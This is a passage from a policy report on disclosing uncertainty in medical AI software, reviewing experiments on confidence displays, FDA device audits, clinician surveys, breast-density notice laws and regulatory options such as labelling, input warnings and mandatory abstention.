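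Experts can also accept a wrong answer despite an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts looked at images of blood cells with the AI's prediction and its uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the display was misleading in those cases. The experts might have accepted even more wrong predictions without the scores, but the study did not test this.

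An earlier experiment on skin cancer had a more encouraging result. Clinicians were more accurate when the AI gave a probability for each possible diagnosis than when they had no support, according to Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. A single probability of malignancy did not have this benefit. The comparison was with no AI, so the improvement may have come from the advice rather than the display of uncertainty.

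### Showing error rates

Gomez and colleagues also tested performance-level figures on the screen. They recruited 121 US clinicians who see patients remotely and asked them to diagnose strep throat from a description and a photograph. Each clinician first judged four patients with the Centor score, a familiar checklist of symptoms, and then four with a mock-up of an AI tool. The tool showed 39 clinicians its sensitivity, specificity and predictive values beside those of a rapid strep test. It showed the others either similar photographs or the features that had influenced the AI.

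The clinicians who saw error rates detected 62% of strep cases, almost the same as the other two AI groups (60% and 62%). They trusted the AI less than the Centor score (4.65 versus 4.95 on a seven-point scale) and said they understood it less well. They also recommended a confirmatory test for 45% of the patients who did not have strep, compared with 30% when they used the Centor score.

The three AI groups did not differ significantly in trust or in the tests they recommended, so the clinicians who ordered extra tests may have been reacting to an unfamiliar tool rather than to the error rates. The extra tests looked unnecessary because the AI was right about every patient. If it had made mistakes, some of those tests would have caught them.

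Disclosing error rates could also lead people to rely too much on software. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, cite an earlier study in which stating an AI's accuracy made people rely on it more, even when the stated accuracy was 50% on a question with two possible answers, which is no better than chance. The finding suggests that people may take any official-looking figure as an endorsement.

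### Percentages, frequencies and intervals

Cao and colleagues compared ways of presenting the same uncertainty. Their participants were lay people, who judged whether photographs showed skin cancer or a harmless mole. Each participant gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change the answer. Some saw no confidence figure. Others saw the AI's raw percentage, a percentage corrected to match its actual accuracy, or the corrected figure as a frequency, such as nine out of ten similar cases.

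The corrected percentage was no more useful than the raw one. Only the frequency helped participants adjust how much they relied on the AI, and it also reduced their tendency to favour their first judgement. Better calibration may therefore help little if users cannot interpret the result. However, the model was not badly calibrated to begin with, so the correction changed the percentages less than it would for a very overconfident model.

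Participants' willingness to change their answer also depended on what they had first answered, because they preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer. Clinicians may have similar preferences. A doctor who fears missing sepsis could ignore "10% risk" and act on "90% risk" even if both figures were equally reliable.

Frequencies are easy to write for a single risk but awkward for an interval, and intervals can be misread. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed nurses and shift planners forecasts of staffing needs with 95% prediction intervals. The participants often misread the intervals and became less confident in their decisions. Forecasting staffing differs from diagnosing a patient, but these were health professionals using a standard statistical format in their own field.

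Explaining the uncertainty may not make much difference either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. Explaining its uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

### Uncertainty in language-model answers

A written answer can contain several claims, some more doubtful than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how finely software should mark this doubt. They gave 192 lay people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each doubtful word.

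None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. But the displays did change how people behaved:

- **Word shading** increased agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six points both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out.
- **Scores for each step** discouraged checking. Participants clicked the links in the answer for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and they made fewer web searches. They also became less confident in their own answers.
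- **A single score** did not change agreement or checking significantly, but it too lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

The result for the steps is the most worrying for a regulator because this display looks the most thorough. In this experiment, people partly relied on the marking of doubtful claims instead of using it to decide what to check. One participant said there was no need to verify anything because the tool had summarised all the key information.

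The researchers excluded anyone with a medical job. Clinicians might respond differently, because a doctor who sees shading on a drug dose may already know the right dose. The uncertainty figures were also unreliable, since the researchers kept the model's overconfident scores to reflect how current methods behave.

### Does the figure identify the errors?

A display cannot help users reject wrong advice if its figures are unrelated to whether the advice is wrong. Küper and colleagues showed dermatologists AI percentages that were each placed at random between 15 and 25 points from the end of the scale, whether the advice was right or wrong. A dermatologist who treated a less extreme figure as a warning would have gained nothing from it.

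*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared accurate and inaccurate warnings directly, though in a puzzle rather than in medicine. Its 210 participants judged whether an AI partner had picked the right puzzle piece. Most could not see the board. With only the AI's usual messages to go on, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and an expression of doubt to the messages about wrong moves, participants accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

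The display succeeded when the researchers, who already knew which moves were wrong, chose where to express doubt. When they placed the doubt according to the model's own uncertainty instead, participants deferred to it but did not make better decisions. The model was more uncertain about a wrong move than a right one only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such poorly placed warnings can do more harm than good.

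Even an accurate confidence score may not improve people's decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people predicted incomes with an AI's help. According to Poelitz and colleagues, they accepted suggestions more often when the AI's confidence was high, which is how a confidence score is meant to work. But their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. By contrast, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on answering questions with AI partners, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers.

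The 2020 result suggests that a confidence display is most useful when the clinician can do something the software cannot. For example, if the software's confidence is low because a blood test is missing, a nurse can arrange the test or examine the patient, but if it is low because a scan is ambiguous, the radiologist may be unsure for the same reason. None of these experiments tested a warning that an input is missing, so it is plausible but unproven that such a warning would be more useful than a confidence figure.

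### Experience and time pressure

Less experienced clinicians tend to be more influenced by software, whether its advice is right or wrong. Jabbour and colleagues compared physicians with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. Wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by 10 points and the other group's by 18. Withholding the advice restored 2 points for physicians and 13 for the others. Both groups still missed more treatments when the software withheld its advice.

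Familiarity with such software may protect against that error. When the software abstained, missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision support before and by 13 points among those who had not. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance because the groups were too small. The experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so experience with software may not explain the difference.

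*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 21 clinicians. When the software was wrong, trainees made the correct decision 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. These percentages imply that only about ten decisions involved wrong advice, so the difference is a warning sign and not a reliable estimate. The software did not display its confidence, so the study cannot show whether displaying it would have helped the trainees.

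Correct advice can help people more when they have less expertise. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), marking the relevant area of a chest X-ray improved accuracy by about 6 points among physicians who were not radiologists. Radiologists improved by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. In the study by Küper and colleagues, more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI but gained about as much accuracy as those with five years' experience or less.

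A display that suits a specialist may be unsafe for a trainee. A manufacturer that tested its confidence display only on radiologists would not know how emergency doctors would use it.

Time pressure is largely missing from this research. The clinicians who treated respiratory failure could stop the survey and come back later. Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that their experiment did not include high-pressure decisions. They found that low confidence scores were associated with slower diagnoses. A radiologist reading a scan may welcome a few more seconds, but a nurse who receives dozens of alerts in a shift may not have them. FDA argues that automation bias increases in urgent situations, and these experiments neither confirm nor contradict that.

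### How much the experiments can settle

An experiment can measure the effect of displaying confidence only if it gives people the same advice with and without the display, and some of that advice is wrong. Several of the studies fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

| Experiment | Participants | Same advice with and without the display? | Any wrong advice? | Effect of the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
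| Jabbour and colleagues | 259 clinicians | Yes, for withholding | Yes | Fewer unneeded treatments, but no fewer missed ones |
| Rezaeian and colleagues (2024) | 28 clinicians | Yes, in a fixed order | Yes | No detectable change from adding probabilities |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Gomez and colleagues | 121 clinicians | No | No | Unknown |
| Cao and colleagues | Lay people | Yes | Yes | Only frequencies helped people adjust their reliance |
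| Villavicencio and colleagues | 192 lay people | Yes | Yes | No significant change in accuracy |
| Poelitz and colleagues | 210 people, with a puzzle | Yes | Yes | Better judgments, if the warnings were accurate |

The clearest evidence that a display can help therefore comes from lay people rather than clinicians. Lay people may need more help with percentages than doctors do, but they also have less knowledge to challenge the software. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

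Gaube and colleagues gave 222 physicians only correct advice. Following it could only help them, so a display that encouraged blind trust would have scored well.

Unrealistic error rates can also reverse a result. For the invented doctor, the display reduced the share of correct advice they followed from 75% to about 69%, and the share of wrong advice from 50% to 25%. With software that was wrong 20% of the time, the doctor's accuracy stayed at 70%. If the software were wrong half the time, as in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the same change in behaviour would raise accuracy from about 63% to 72%. If it were wrong only 5% of the time, accuracy would fall from about 74% to 69%. A display that improves accuracy in the laboratory could therefore reduce it in a hospital with better software. People who notice frequent mistakes may also become more suspicious of the software,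 which would change how they respond to its advice.

Researchers include so many errors to reduce the number of cases they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in how often clinicians follow wrong advice, they need about 390 decisions with wrong advice in each group. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, that requires about 7,800 cases per group, and more if each clinician contributes many decisions. A survey of a few hundred volunteers cannot collect enough decisions with wrong advice unless researchers add errors.

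Most participants were also new to the software and used it for only a few cases. Poelitz and colleagues cite research in which people's acceptance of an AI's advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on its stated confidence. Clinicians who use a tool for months might learn when it fails and stop looking at its confidence score, or they might learn that the score is worth checking.

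A hospital that already uses decision support software could run an extended trial of a confidence display, switching it on in randomly chosen wards and leaving the advice unchanged everywhere. Researchers would then compare how often clinicians followed correct and incorrect advice with and without the display, using patients' eventual diagnoses to determine which advice was correct.

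## What products show today, and what happens when disclosure is used in practice

Most of the image-reading software that FDA has cleared gives clinicians a yes-or-no flag without showing how uncertain each result is. Clinicians say they want more than that. But no study appears to isolate the effect of legally requiring software to display its uncertainty. The closest real-world test is a US rule on letters that tell women whether dense breast tissue makes their mammogram less reliable.

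### What marketed products show

FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by October 2026, according to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*. The most useful count of what such devices show clinicians comes from *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024), which examined only 104 of them, all products for interpreting medical images that FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023.

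Triage software, which moves suspicious scans up the queue, made up 59% of the products. Its main output is whether it has flagged the scan. Another 19% marked suspicious areas on the image, and a mark is usually a yes-or-no output too. Far fewer products graded their findings. Among those that did, numerical scores were three times as common as categories such as low, medium and high suspicion.

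A numerical score is not necessarily a probability. McNamara and colleagues counted any numerical scale, typically one with at least ten steps. A radiologist who sees a 7 out of 10 knows that the software rated the scan as more suspicious than one scored 4, but not what share of scans scored 7 show cancer. The share of products that show clinicians how far to trust an output is therefore probably smaller than the share that show a number.

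The absence of a flag can mislead clinicians. FDA has reminded health care providers by letter that triage software for blocked brain arteries is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage. The need for a reminder suggests that not everyone understood that an unflagged scan may still be abnormal.

This count is three years old, and newer work does not replace it. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* classifies 1,482 listings but puts risk scores and alerts in the same category.

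### What manufacturers publish

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) reviews FDA's public summaries for all 168 such devices authorised in 2024. Only 49 summaries (29%) gave both sensitivity and specificity. Some of these omissions may be justified, since the measures do not suit software that sharpens images, for example. The researchers also recorded any confidence intervals they found, but their main results do not include the number of summaries that had one.

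Readers often could not calculate the missing interval themselves. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an audit of 691 devices, found that 53% of summaries gave no sample size and 47% did not describe the study design. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. If half of those 300 people had the condition and the software detected 80% of them, the 95% interval for sensitivity would run from about 73% to 86%.

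Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, come closest to counting uncertainty estimates. They screened 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025, set aside 586 for lack of relevant evidence and analysed the remaining 519. They found evidence of "robustness" in 299 summaries (58% of those analysed and 27% of those screened). This category includes uncertainty estimation but also stress tests, the handling of missing data and performance on noisy images. At most 299 summaries therefore had an uncertainty estimate, and probably far fewer did, because most of the robustness evidence concerned whether the software gives the same result twice.

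In the same audit, the share of analysed summaries with evidence on usability, such as testing with clinicians, fell from 36% in 2021 to 16% in 2025. This is discouraging because manufacturers that had to add a confidence display would need that kind of testing.

These audits cover only public information. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* cautions that manufacturers may have given the FDA information that is not on its website. The labelling may also contain more detail than the summary. Triage software, the most common type in the 2024 count, comes under the FDA regulation that requires confidence intervals in the labelling, so a manufacturer could comply and still appear to disclose little in an audit of summaries. Hospitals would have to ask for the manuals to compare products.

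Public information about these products can also be incomplete in Europe. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* assessed 14 radiology products certified for the EU market. For eleven, the public material fully described the intended use, including the input and the output. For one of the other three, which checks for lung nodules and pneumonia, the material did not make clear what form the output takes, so a buyer could not have told from it whether the product shows a probability or a flag.

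### What clinicians say they want

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs about what software should show when it is unsure. Three-quarters were physicians, and most respondents came from one university hospital system. The survey concerned AI agents that issue prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one, which goes well beyond decision support. Utah is piloting such a system to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs.

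Respondents considered two cases in which the agent had stopped and passed the case to a clinician. In one, the medical evidence did not clearly favour any treatment (aleatoric uncertainty). In the other, the agent had seen too few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty).

| Preferred display | Evidence is ambiguous | Model lacks knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
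| Abstention: the patient's data and no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

These clinicians wanted to know why the software's output was uncertain, and many wanted a different screen depending on the reason. A single confidence score would not show them that reason. Even when the cause was a gap in the model's knowledge, just under half wanted the software to abstain.

The setting is unusual, but once the agent has handed over a case, the clinician is in much the same position as someone using decision support. A bigger problem is that the respondents disliked autonomous prescribing. No more than about 5% supported it for new prescriptions, and people who don't want an AI to act may also prefer it to stay silent.

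The respondents cared about calibration too. They rated two agents against one that never passes a case to a clinician, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better for patient safety. An agent that escalates cases based on calibrated confidence scored 3.7. One that uses uncalibrated confidence scored 2.1, below the midpoint, so on average they thought it less safe than an agent that never escalates. Only 5% wanted AI companies to set the confidence level at which an agent must stop.

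Disclosing uncertainty may also shift some of the blame to the clinician. LaRocco and colleagues asked respondents about a prescription that a clinician had reviewed and approved, and that then harmed the patient. Respondents held the clinician slightly more responsible if the software agent had reported low confidence than if it had reported high confidence. The difference was small, 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 5. Still, doctors might reasonably fear that any "low confidence" label will later count as a warning they ignored.

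### What users of deployed tools say

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who had used AI on chest X-rays every day for four years. The radiologists considered both a heat map of suspicious areas and a confidence level for each finding essential. One said she trusted the software more when it showed confidence levels, while another cared mainly about the heat map and only a little about the confidence level. Several also worried about clutter.

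Even after four years of daily use, they also wanted to know how the software calculates its confidence scores, which suggests that users can see a number for years without being sure what it means. One of the AI developers in the study described a related mistake, which is to assume that a high confidence score guarantees that the heat map points to the right place.

The radiologists knew from experience, not from the software's scores, that it tends to flag nipple shadows and heart monitor leads as disease, and they rechecked the findings it often gets wrong. Several described reading the X-ray themselves before consulting the AI, which gives some protection against automation bias. A trainee might not have that habit, and one senior radiologist thought new graduates were more likely to accept the output without question.

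Doctors with less training in X-rays used similar software differently. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore. The software labelled each chest X-ray "normal" or "abnormal". Doctors could act on a "normal" result at once, while "abnormal" X-rays went to the front of the radiologists' queue.

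The clinic had set the software to miss few abnormalities. In a local validation study, its sensitivity was 93% and its specificity 72%. Doctors noticed that it "overcalled" abnormalities and often waited for the radiologist when it flagged one. Some asked for the sensitivity and specificity before they would trust it. One had heard at a briefing that the sensitivity was high, and found this reassuring when a result was normal.

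Those figures may not have held in the clinic. Over ten weeks in 2025, the software called 410 of 587 X-rays abnormal, or 70%. With 93% sensitivity and 72% specificity, that would happen only if about 64% of the X-rays were abnormal. Kuang and colleagues note that many primary care X-rays show nothing important, so 64% seems high. The software may have raised more false alarms than the briefing led doctors to expect, although the study did not measure this.

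Some clinicians reject a bare risk score. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* reports that kidney specialists and obstetricians told the system's designers that a single score did not show how the patient had reached that level of risk. The designers built a chart of the patient's risk over time instead. An uncertainty interval around the latest score would not have addressed the clinicians' objection.

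### Why these preferences do not settle the matter

What clinicians ask for may not help them. Nearly half of the prescribers surveyed wanted the software to withhold its recommendation when it lacked knowledge. Yet in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians whose software withheld doubtful advice missed more needed treatments than they did with no software. Clinicians answering a survey have no way to notice that they make this kind of error.

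Clinicians may also struggle with figures that a disclosure rule would naturally include. In a lung scan reading simulation described in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, radiologists said positive and negative predictive values were hard to interpret.

Records of what clinicians do with deployed software would be better evidence, but they are hard to find. Neither interview study logged behaviour. In Singapore, doctors could override the software by sending a "normal" X-ray for an early report or by acting on an "abnormal" one before the report arrived. The study does not report how often they did either. Ideally, a hospital would publish how often its staff overrode a tool at each level of displayed confidence, and how often those overrides were right. Software can log most of this automatically, so manufacturers and hospitals may already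 hold the data.

Even trials of whole products are rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* states its main finding in its title, though it may have missed studies that manufacturers never made public. When so few products have been tested on patient outcomes, a trial of a single on-screen element is a lot to expect.

### A real mandate: breast-density notices

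Dense breast tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide a tumour. A woman with dense breasts therefore has more reason to doubt a negative result. An FDA rule has required breast density notices in all 50 states since 10 September 2024, according to *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?* The notice tells each woman whether her breast tissue is dense. If it is, the notice explains that this makes cancer harder to find, mentions that other imaging tests may help some people, and suggests talking to a health care provider.

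Connecticut passed the first state law on such notices in 2009, and 37 states had one by March 2019, according to *Breast cancer supplemental screening*. Berg and Pushkin (2018), in *Comment on Thigpen D. et al. The Role of Ultrasound in Screening*, point out that six of these laws did not require anyone to tell a woman that she herself had dense breasts. New Jersey's notice told every woman that she might have them. Like performance-level disclosure for software, this was true of women in general but little help to any one of them. Eleven other states required the notice to give the woman's own density category.

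The wording of breast density notices seems to have made a large difference to further testing. Healio's *Dense breast notification laws with added mandate linked to increased ultrasound* (2019) reports a study of more than 1.4 million mammograms from 2014 and 2015, among privately insured women aged 40 to 59. The study compared nine states that had notice laws with 25 that did not. Where notices had to mention the possible benefits of extra screening, there were 10.5 more ultrasounds and 0.37 more detected cancers per 1,000 mammograms than in states without a law, or one extra cancer for about every 28 extra ultrasounds. Where notices were generic, neither figure differed significantly from states without a law. Susan Busch, who led the study, says in ecancer's *Breast ultrasound and cancer detection rates increased under new laws* that specific information about additional tests works better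 than vague advice to talk to a doctor.

States that chose stronger wording may have differed in other ways, such as insurance coverage for ultrasound. A newer analysis, reported by ReachMD, partly addresses this problem by tracking ultrasound use over time. The difference between states was near zero before the laws and 47 additional ultrasounds per 1,000 women afterwards. Women again had more ultrasounds where the notice mentioned extra screening. The analysis did not cover cancers or deaths.

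Not every study found a change. Rapaport reports on a study of check-ups in which doctors ordered screening ultrasounds for around 3% of women both before and after the laws passed. One of the researchers suggested that doctors may think the risks of ultrasound screening outweigh its benefits for most women with dense breasts. Extra scans can find tumours that would never have caused harm. If those doctors are right, an increase in ultrasounds would not show that the notices worked.

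**Understanding and anxiety.** The best evidence on how women react comes from a randomised trial in Australia, reported by Nickel, Ormiston-Smith and colleagues in *Impact of population based breast density notification*. The trial took place in Queensland's public screening programme and analysed the answers of 2,401 women with dense breasts. Some received the usual results letter, which does not mention density. The others also learned that they had dense breasts, with a written or online video explanation. The table combines figures from the paper and from BMJ Group's *Telling women as part of mammography screening that they have dense breasts*.

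| Eight weeks after screening | No notice | Notice with written explanation | Notice with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt anxious | 18% | 20.8% | 20.5% |
| Felt confused | 2.7% | 11.5% | 9% |
| Intended to discuss the results with their GP | 12.9% | 22.8% | 19.4% |
| Did not intend to have extra screening | 91.3% | 78.9% | 81.4% |

The rise in anxiety was small, but confusion at least tripled. The women who received a notice did not feel better informed than the others, and those who got the video felt slightly less informed. Poor drafting is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers had designed the material for people with limited health literacy. More likely, the notice left women wondering what to do about having dense breasts, and BMJ Group observes that there is no clear, evidence-based answer.

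An earlier survey in Western Australia had more favorable results. In *Confusion and Anxiety Following Breast Density Notification*, two-thirds of notified women said that knowing their density made them feel informed, while 21% felt anxious and 23% confused. The survey asked women what they thought of the notice, whereas the Queensland trial compared notified women with women who received no notice. About 21% of notified women were anxious in both studies, but in the trial so were 18% of the women who received no notice. Anyone who surveys clinicians about a new confidence display without a comparison group could similarly overestimate its benefits or its harms.

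### How far the notices resemble a display for clinicians

A density notice is similar to a case-level warning because it tells one person that her own test is less reliable than usual. It gives the reason but no probability, so it is more like a warning about a missing or unfamiliar input than a confidence score.

Doctors, though, already know that a test can miss disease, so a similar message would probably confuse them less than the notice confused women in Queensland. But a woman receives a density notice with her mammogram results, perhaps once a year, while a nurse may see the same software warning many times in a shift and stop reading it. Studies of density notices cannot show how quickly clinicians stop reading repeated warnings.

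The finding about wording is the most likely to carry over to clinical decision support. Generic notices changed little, but notices that named a next step led to more scans. By analogy, "no blood count available: order one and rescore" should do more than "low confidence", though nobody seems to have tested this with clinicians. However, a prompt to order a test will produce more tests whether or not patients benefit. Counting blood tests after such a rule took effect would show that staff had read the message, but researchers would also have to count missed and late diagnoses to find out whether it helped.

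## Choosing what to require, of which software, and how to enforce it

Breast-density notices changed behaviour mainly when they included a next step, so how a disclosure rule is designed may matter as much as whether there is one. A regulator has six main options and can combine them. The more demanding options give clinicians information while they are making a decision, but they cost more and there is weaker evidence that they help.

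Suppose the invented sepsis tool estimates a patient's risk at 14%, above its 10% threshold for alerting staff. The interval around that estimate is 5% to 35%, and the patient's record has no blood count.

| Option | What the nurse sees | What others can see |
|---|---|---|
| No new duty | "Sepsis alert" | Whatever current law requires |
| Performance figures in the labelling | "Sepsis alert" | Sensitivity of 80% (67% to 89%), and the patients tested |
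| Error data on request | "Sepsis alert" | Detailed results by hospital and patient group, for anyone who asks |
| Input and limitation warnings | "Sepsis alert. No blood count: order one and rescore" | The conditions that trigger a warning |
| Case-level uncertainty | "Sepsis risk 14% (5% to 35%)" | How the software computes the interval |
| Mandatory abstention | "No score: too uncertain. Assess the patient" | How often the tool abstains, and its error rate otherwise |

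### No new duty

*The Regulation of Uncertainty* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) argues that AI is too varied for broad rules. Many systems are not as unpredictable as language models, and a rule written with language models in mind could keep other useful products from patients. Fear of overregulation could also lead the industry to withdraw its support for reasonable safety rules. Coleman and Pencina would put more weight on checking products after they go on sale.

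Pew's *Why FDA Must Increase Transparency of Medical Devices Powered by Artificial Intelligence* argues against leaving disclosure to companies. It describes a sepsis tool that missed two-thirds of cases at one hospital system and often raised false alarms. The developer replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning that should be done before use. If so, hospitals needed to know how well the tool worked both with and without tuning.

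Disclosure also makes checks after sale more effective. A hospital that measures a sensitivity of 60% can tell that something is wrong if the manufacturer has declared 80%. Opponents of a new duty can answer that hospitals are free to demand such figures in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably get them that way, but a small rural hospital has little bargaining power.

### Performance figures in the labelling

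Pew wants FDA to consider requiring more detailed labels, and cites a proposal from researchers at Duke University and the Mayo Clinic for a label similar to a nutrition label. One of its examples shows why the label should describe the patients tested. A Mayo Clinic tool for predicting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, was highly accurate in the clinic's general population but only slightly better than chance in patients who had just had a certain type of heart surgery. A ward treating those surgical patients could not have relied on the tool's overall accuracy.

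A manufacturer that has already tested its product can meet this duty with a short calculation to add a confidence interval. The main doubt is whether anyone will read the result. Paragon Health Institute, a market-oriented US think tank, argued in May 2026 that physicians often neglect drug labels and may not consult a description of a device's training data each time they treat a patient. It added that manufacturers may write such descriptions with their competitors in mind.

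Both points are stronger arguments against requiring descriptions of training data than against requiring error rates. A hospital committee needs to read an error rate only when it chooses or reviews a product, and the rate reveals little about how the manufacturer built the product.

### Error data on request

Full results for every hospital, age group and scanner would make a manual too long. Regulators could instead require manufacturers to supply them on request, a duty like the one laboratories have under ISO 15189. Few clinicians ask laboratories for such data, but hospital committees and researchers, the likely users here, have more reason to ask. The rule would need a deadline for answering, or manufacturers could delay.

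Without such a duty, a patient's lawyer may be the first outsider to see the data, and only after the patient has been harmed. Under Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a claimant with a plausible case can have a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.

### Warnings about inputs and limitations

Software can detect a missing blood count with near certainty and can include the remedy in its warning. *CURE-AI*, a framework for designing clinical AI, argues that software should work out what its uncertainty means for the patient's care, rather than just report a figure, and link it to an action, such as obtaining the missing data, reassessing the patient later or passing the case to a person.

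Unfamiliar patients are harder to detect. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) gives the example of a person whose organs mirror the usual arrangement. A model that locates organs on an MRI scan should report high uncertainty for this person, but whether it does depends on how it estimates uncertainty.

The usual objection is information overload, which FDA and IMDRF recognise as a risk. If the sepsis tool rescored 1,000 inpatients every hour and 100 of them had no blood count, it would produce 2,400 warnings a day. The manufacturer could cut this number sharply by showing the warning once per patient, and only when a blood count could move the risk across the 10% threshold.

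### A voluntary alternative: Digital Similarity Analysis

Paragon Health Institute proposes a voluntary warning system for image readers, called Digital Similarity Analysis. Before a doctor uses the reader, separate software would compare the patient's image with the images the manufacturer used to train and test it. The similarity score would combine four measures:

- how similar the image is to the training images as a whole
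- what share of the training images closely resemble it
- how similar it is to the test images as a whole
- how similar it is to the closest single test image.

The test images would matter more, because the manufacturer used them to check the reader's performance. If the patient's image were an outlier, the doctor could decide not to use the reader, seek further confirmation of its output, or trust the output less.

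The proposal's main strength is that it assesses the individual image instead of the patient's demographic group. A manufacturer can train its software on images from people of every age and ethnicity and still leave out images with unusual features. An older scanner or the way a technician took the image can also make it unusual, and a demographic table would not show that. The manufacturer would not have to publish its training images, because it could run the comparison on its own computers or in a private cloud.

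Paragon Health Institute prefers this to independent certification, which would require images from many populations and machines, and experts to interpret them. It expects certification to be too expensive for some rural hospitals, but gives no cost figures for either approach.

Digital Similarity Analysis is still a proposal. Researchers would have to establish how dissimilar an image must be to justify a warning. The institute suggests a pilot in the Veterans Health Administration, which serves more than 9 million people. The proposal covers only images, so it would not help users of the sepsis tool.

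The larger weakness is that participation is voluntary. Software trained on a narrow set of images would trigger the most warnings, so its manufacturer has the least reason to take part. The institute expects manufacturers to join because the service would reassure buyers, but that depends on buyers asking for it. Its claim that the software would not need FDA approval is also doubtful, since FDA generally treats software that analyses a patient's image for a medical purpose as a device.

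### Case-level uncertainty on the screen

Kompa and colleagues want uncertainty estimates to become "a required part" of bringing machine learning into clinical practice, but they do not say the law should require them. For sepsis, they suggest doctors could focus on patients whose high risk is fairly certain and order more tests for those whose risk is uncertain.

They illustrate the idea with two patients whose estimated risks of heart disease are 55% and 65%. They rebuilt the model 1,000 times, and the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. They would flag the second patient as needing more information. But the flag would matter only if the plausible risks fell on both sides of the doctor's threshold for acting.

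Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues argue in *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (2023) that average accuracy is no answer to a patient who asks "Are you sure?" They favour conformal prediction, which developers can adapt to give extra weight to serious conditions, so that a dangerous but less likely condition stays on the list of possible diagnoses. *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (2025), which shares some of its authors with the earlier paper, extends the demand for individual uncertainty estimates to other high-stakes fields, including banking and defence.

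Kompa and colleagues explain that a general guarantee for one specific patient, rather than an average across patients, is mathematically impossible. Banerji and colleagues therefore promise too much when they describe conformal prediction as a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual. A law that required "the uncertainty for each patient" would need to accept a figure tested on groups, and this should be explained on the screen or in the manual.

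The need is clearest where more data will not be available soon. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* describes a hospital that used more than ten years of CT scans to build a risk model for a rare tumour of the thymus, a gland in the chest. Its radiologists asked how sure they could be about a new patient, since nobody could enlarge the data set. But the paper reports that prediction uncertainty is hard to explain to clinicians.

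Experiments have not yet shown that clinicians make better decisions when they see a confidence figure. A regulator could still require manufacturers to calculate case-level uncertainty without requiring them to display it. Riley and colleagues want this information partly so that outsiders can appraise a model and researchers can see where it needs more data. Manufacturers could report it for both purposes in the manual or a technical report.

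### Mandatory abstention

Kompa and colleagues argue that software should be able to output "I don't know", much as a doctor can ask a colleague for a second opinion. One way to build this in is to set a penalty of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and α, between 0 and 1, for abstaining. The software then minimizes its expected penalty by abstaining whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than α.

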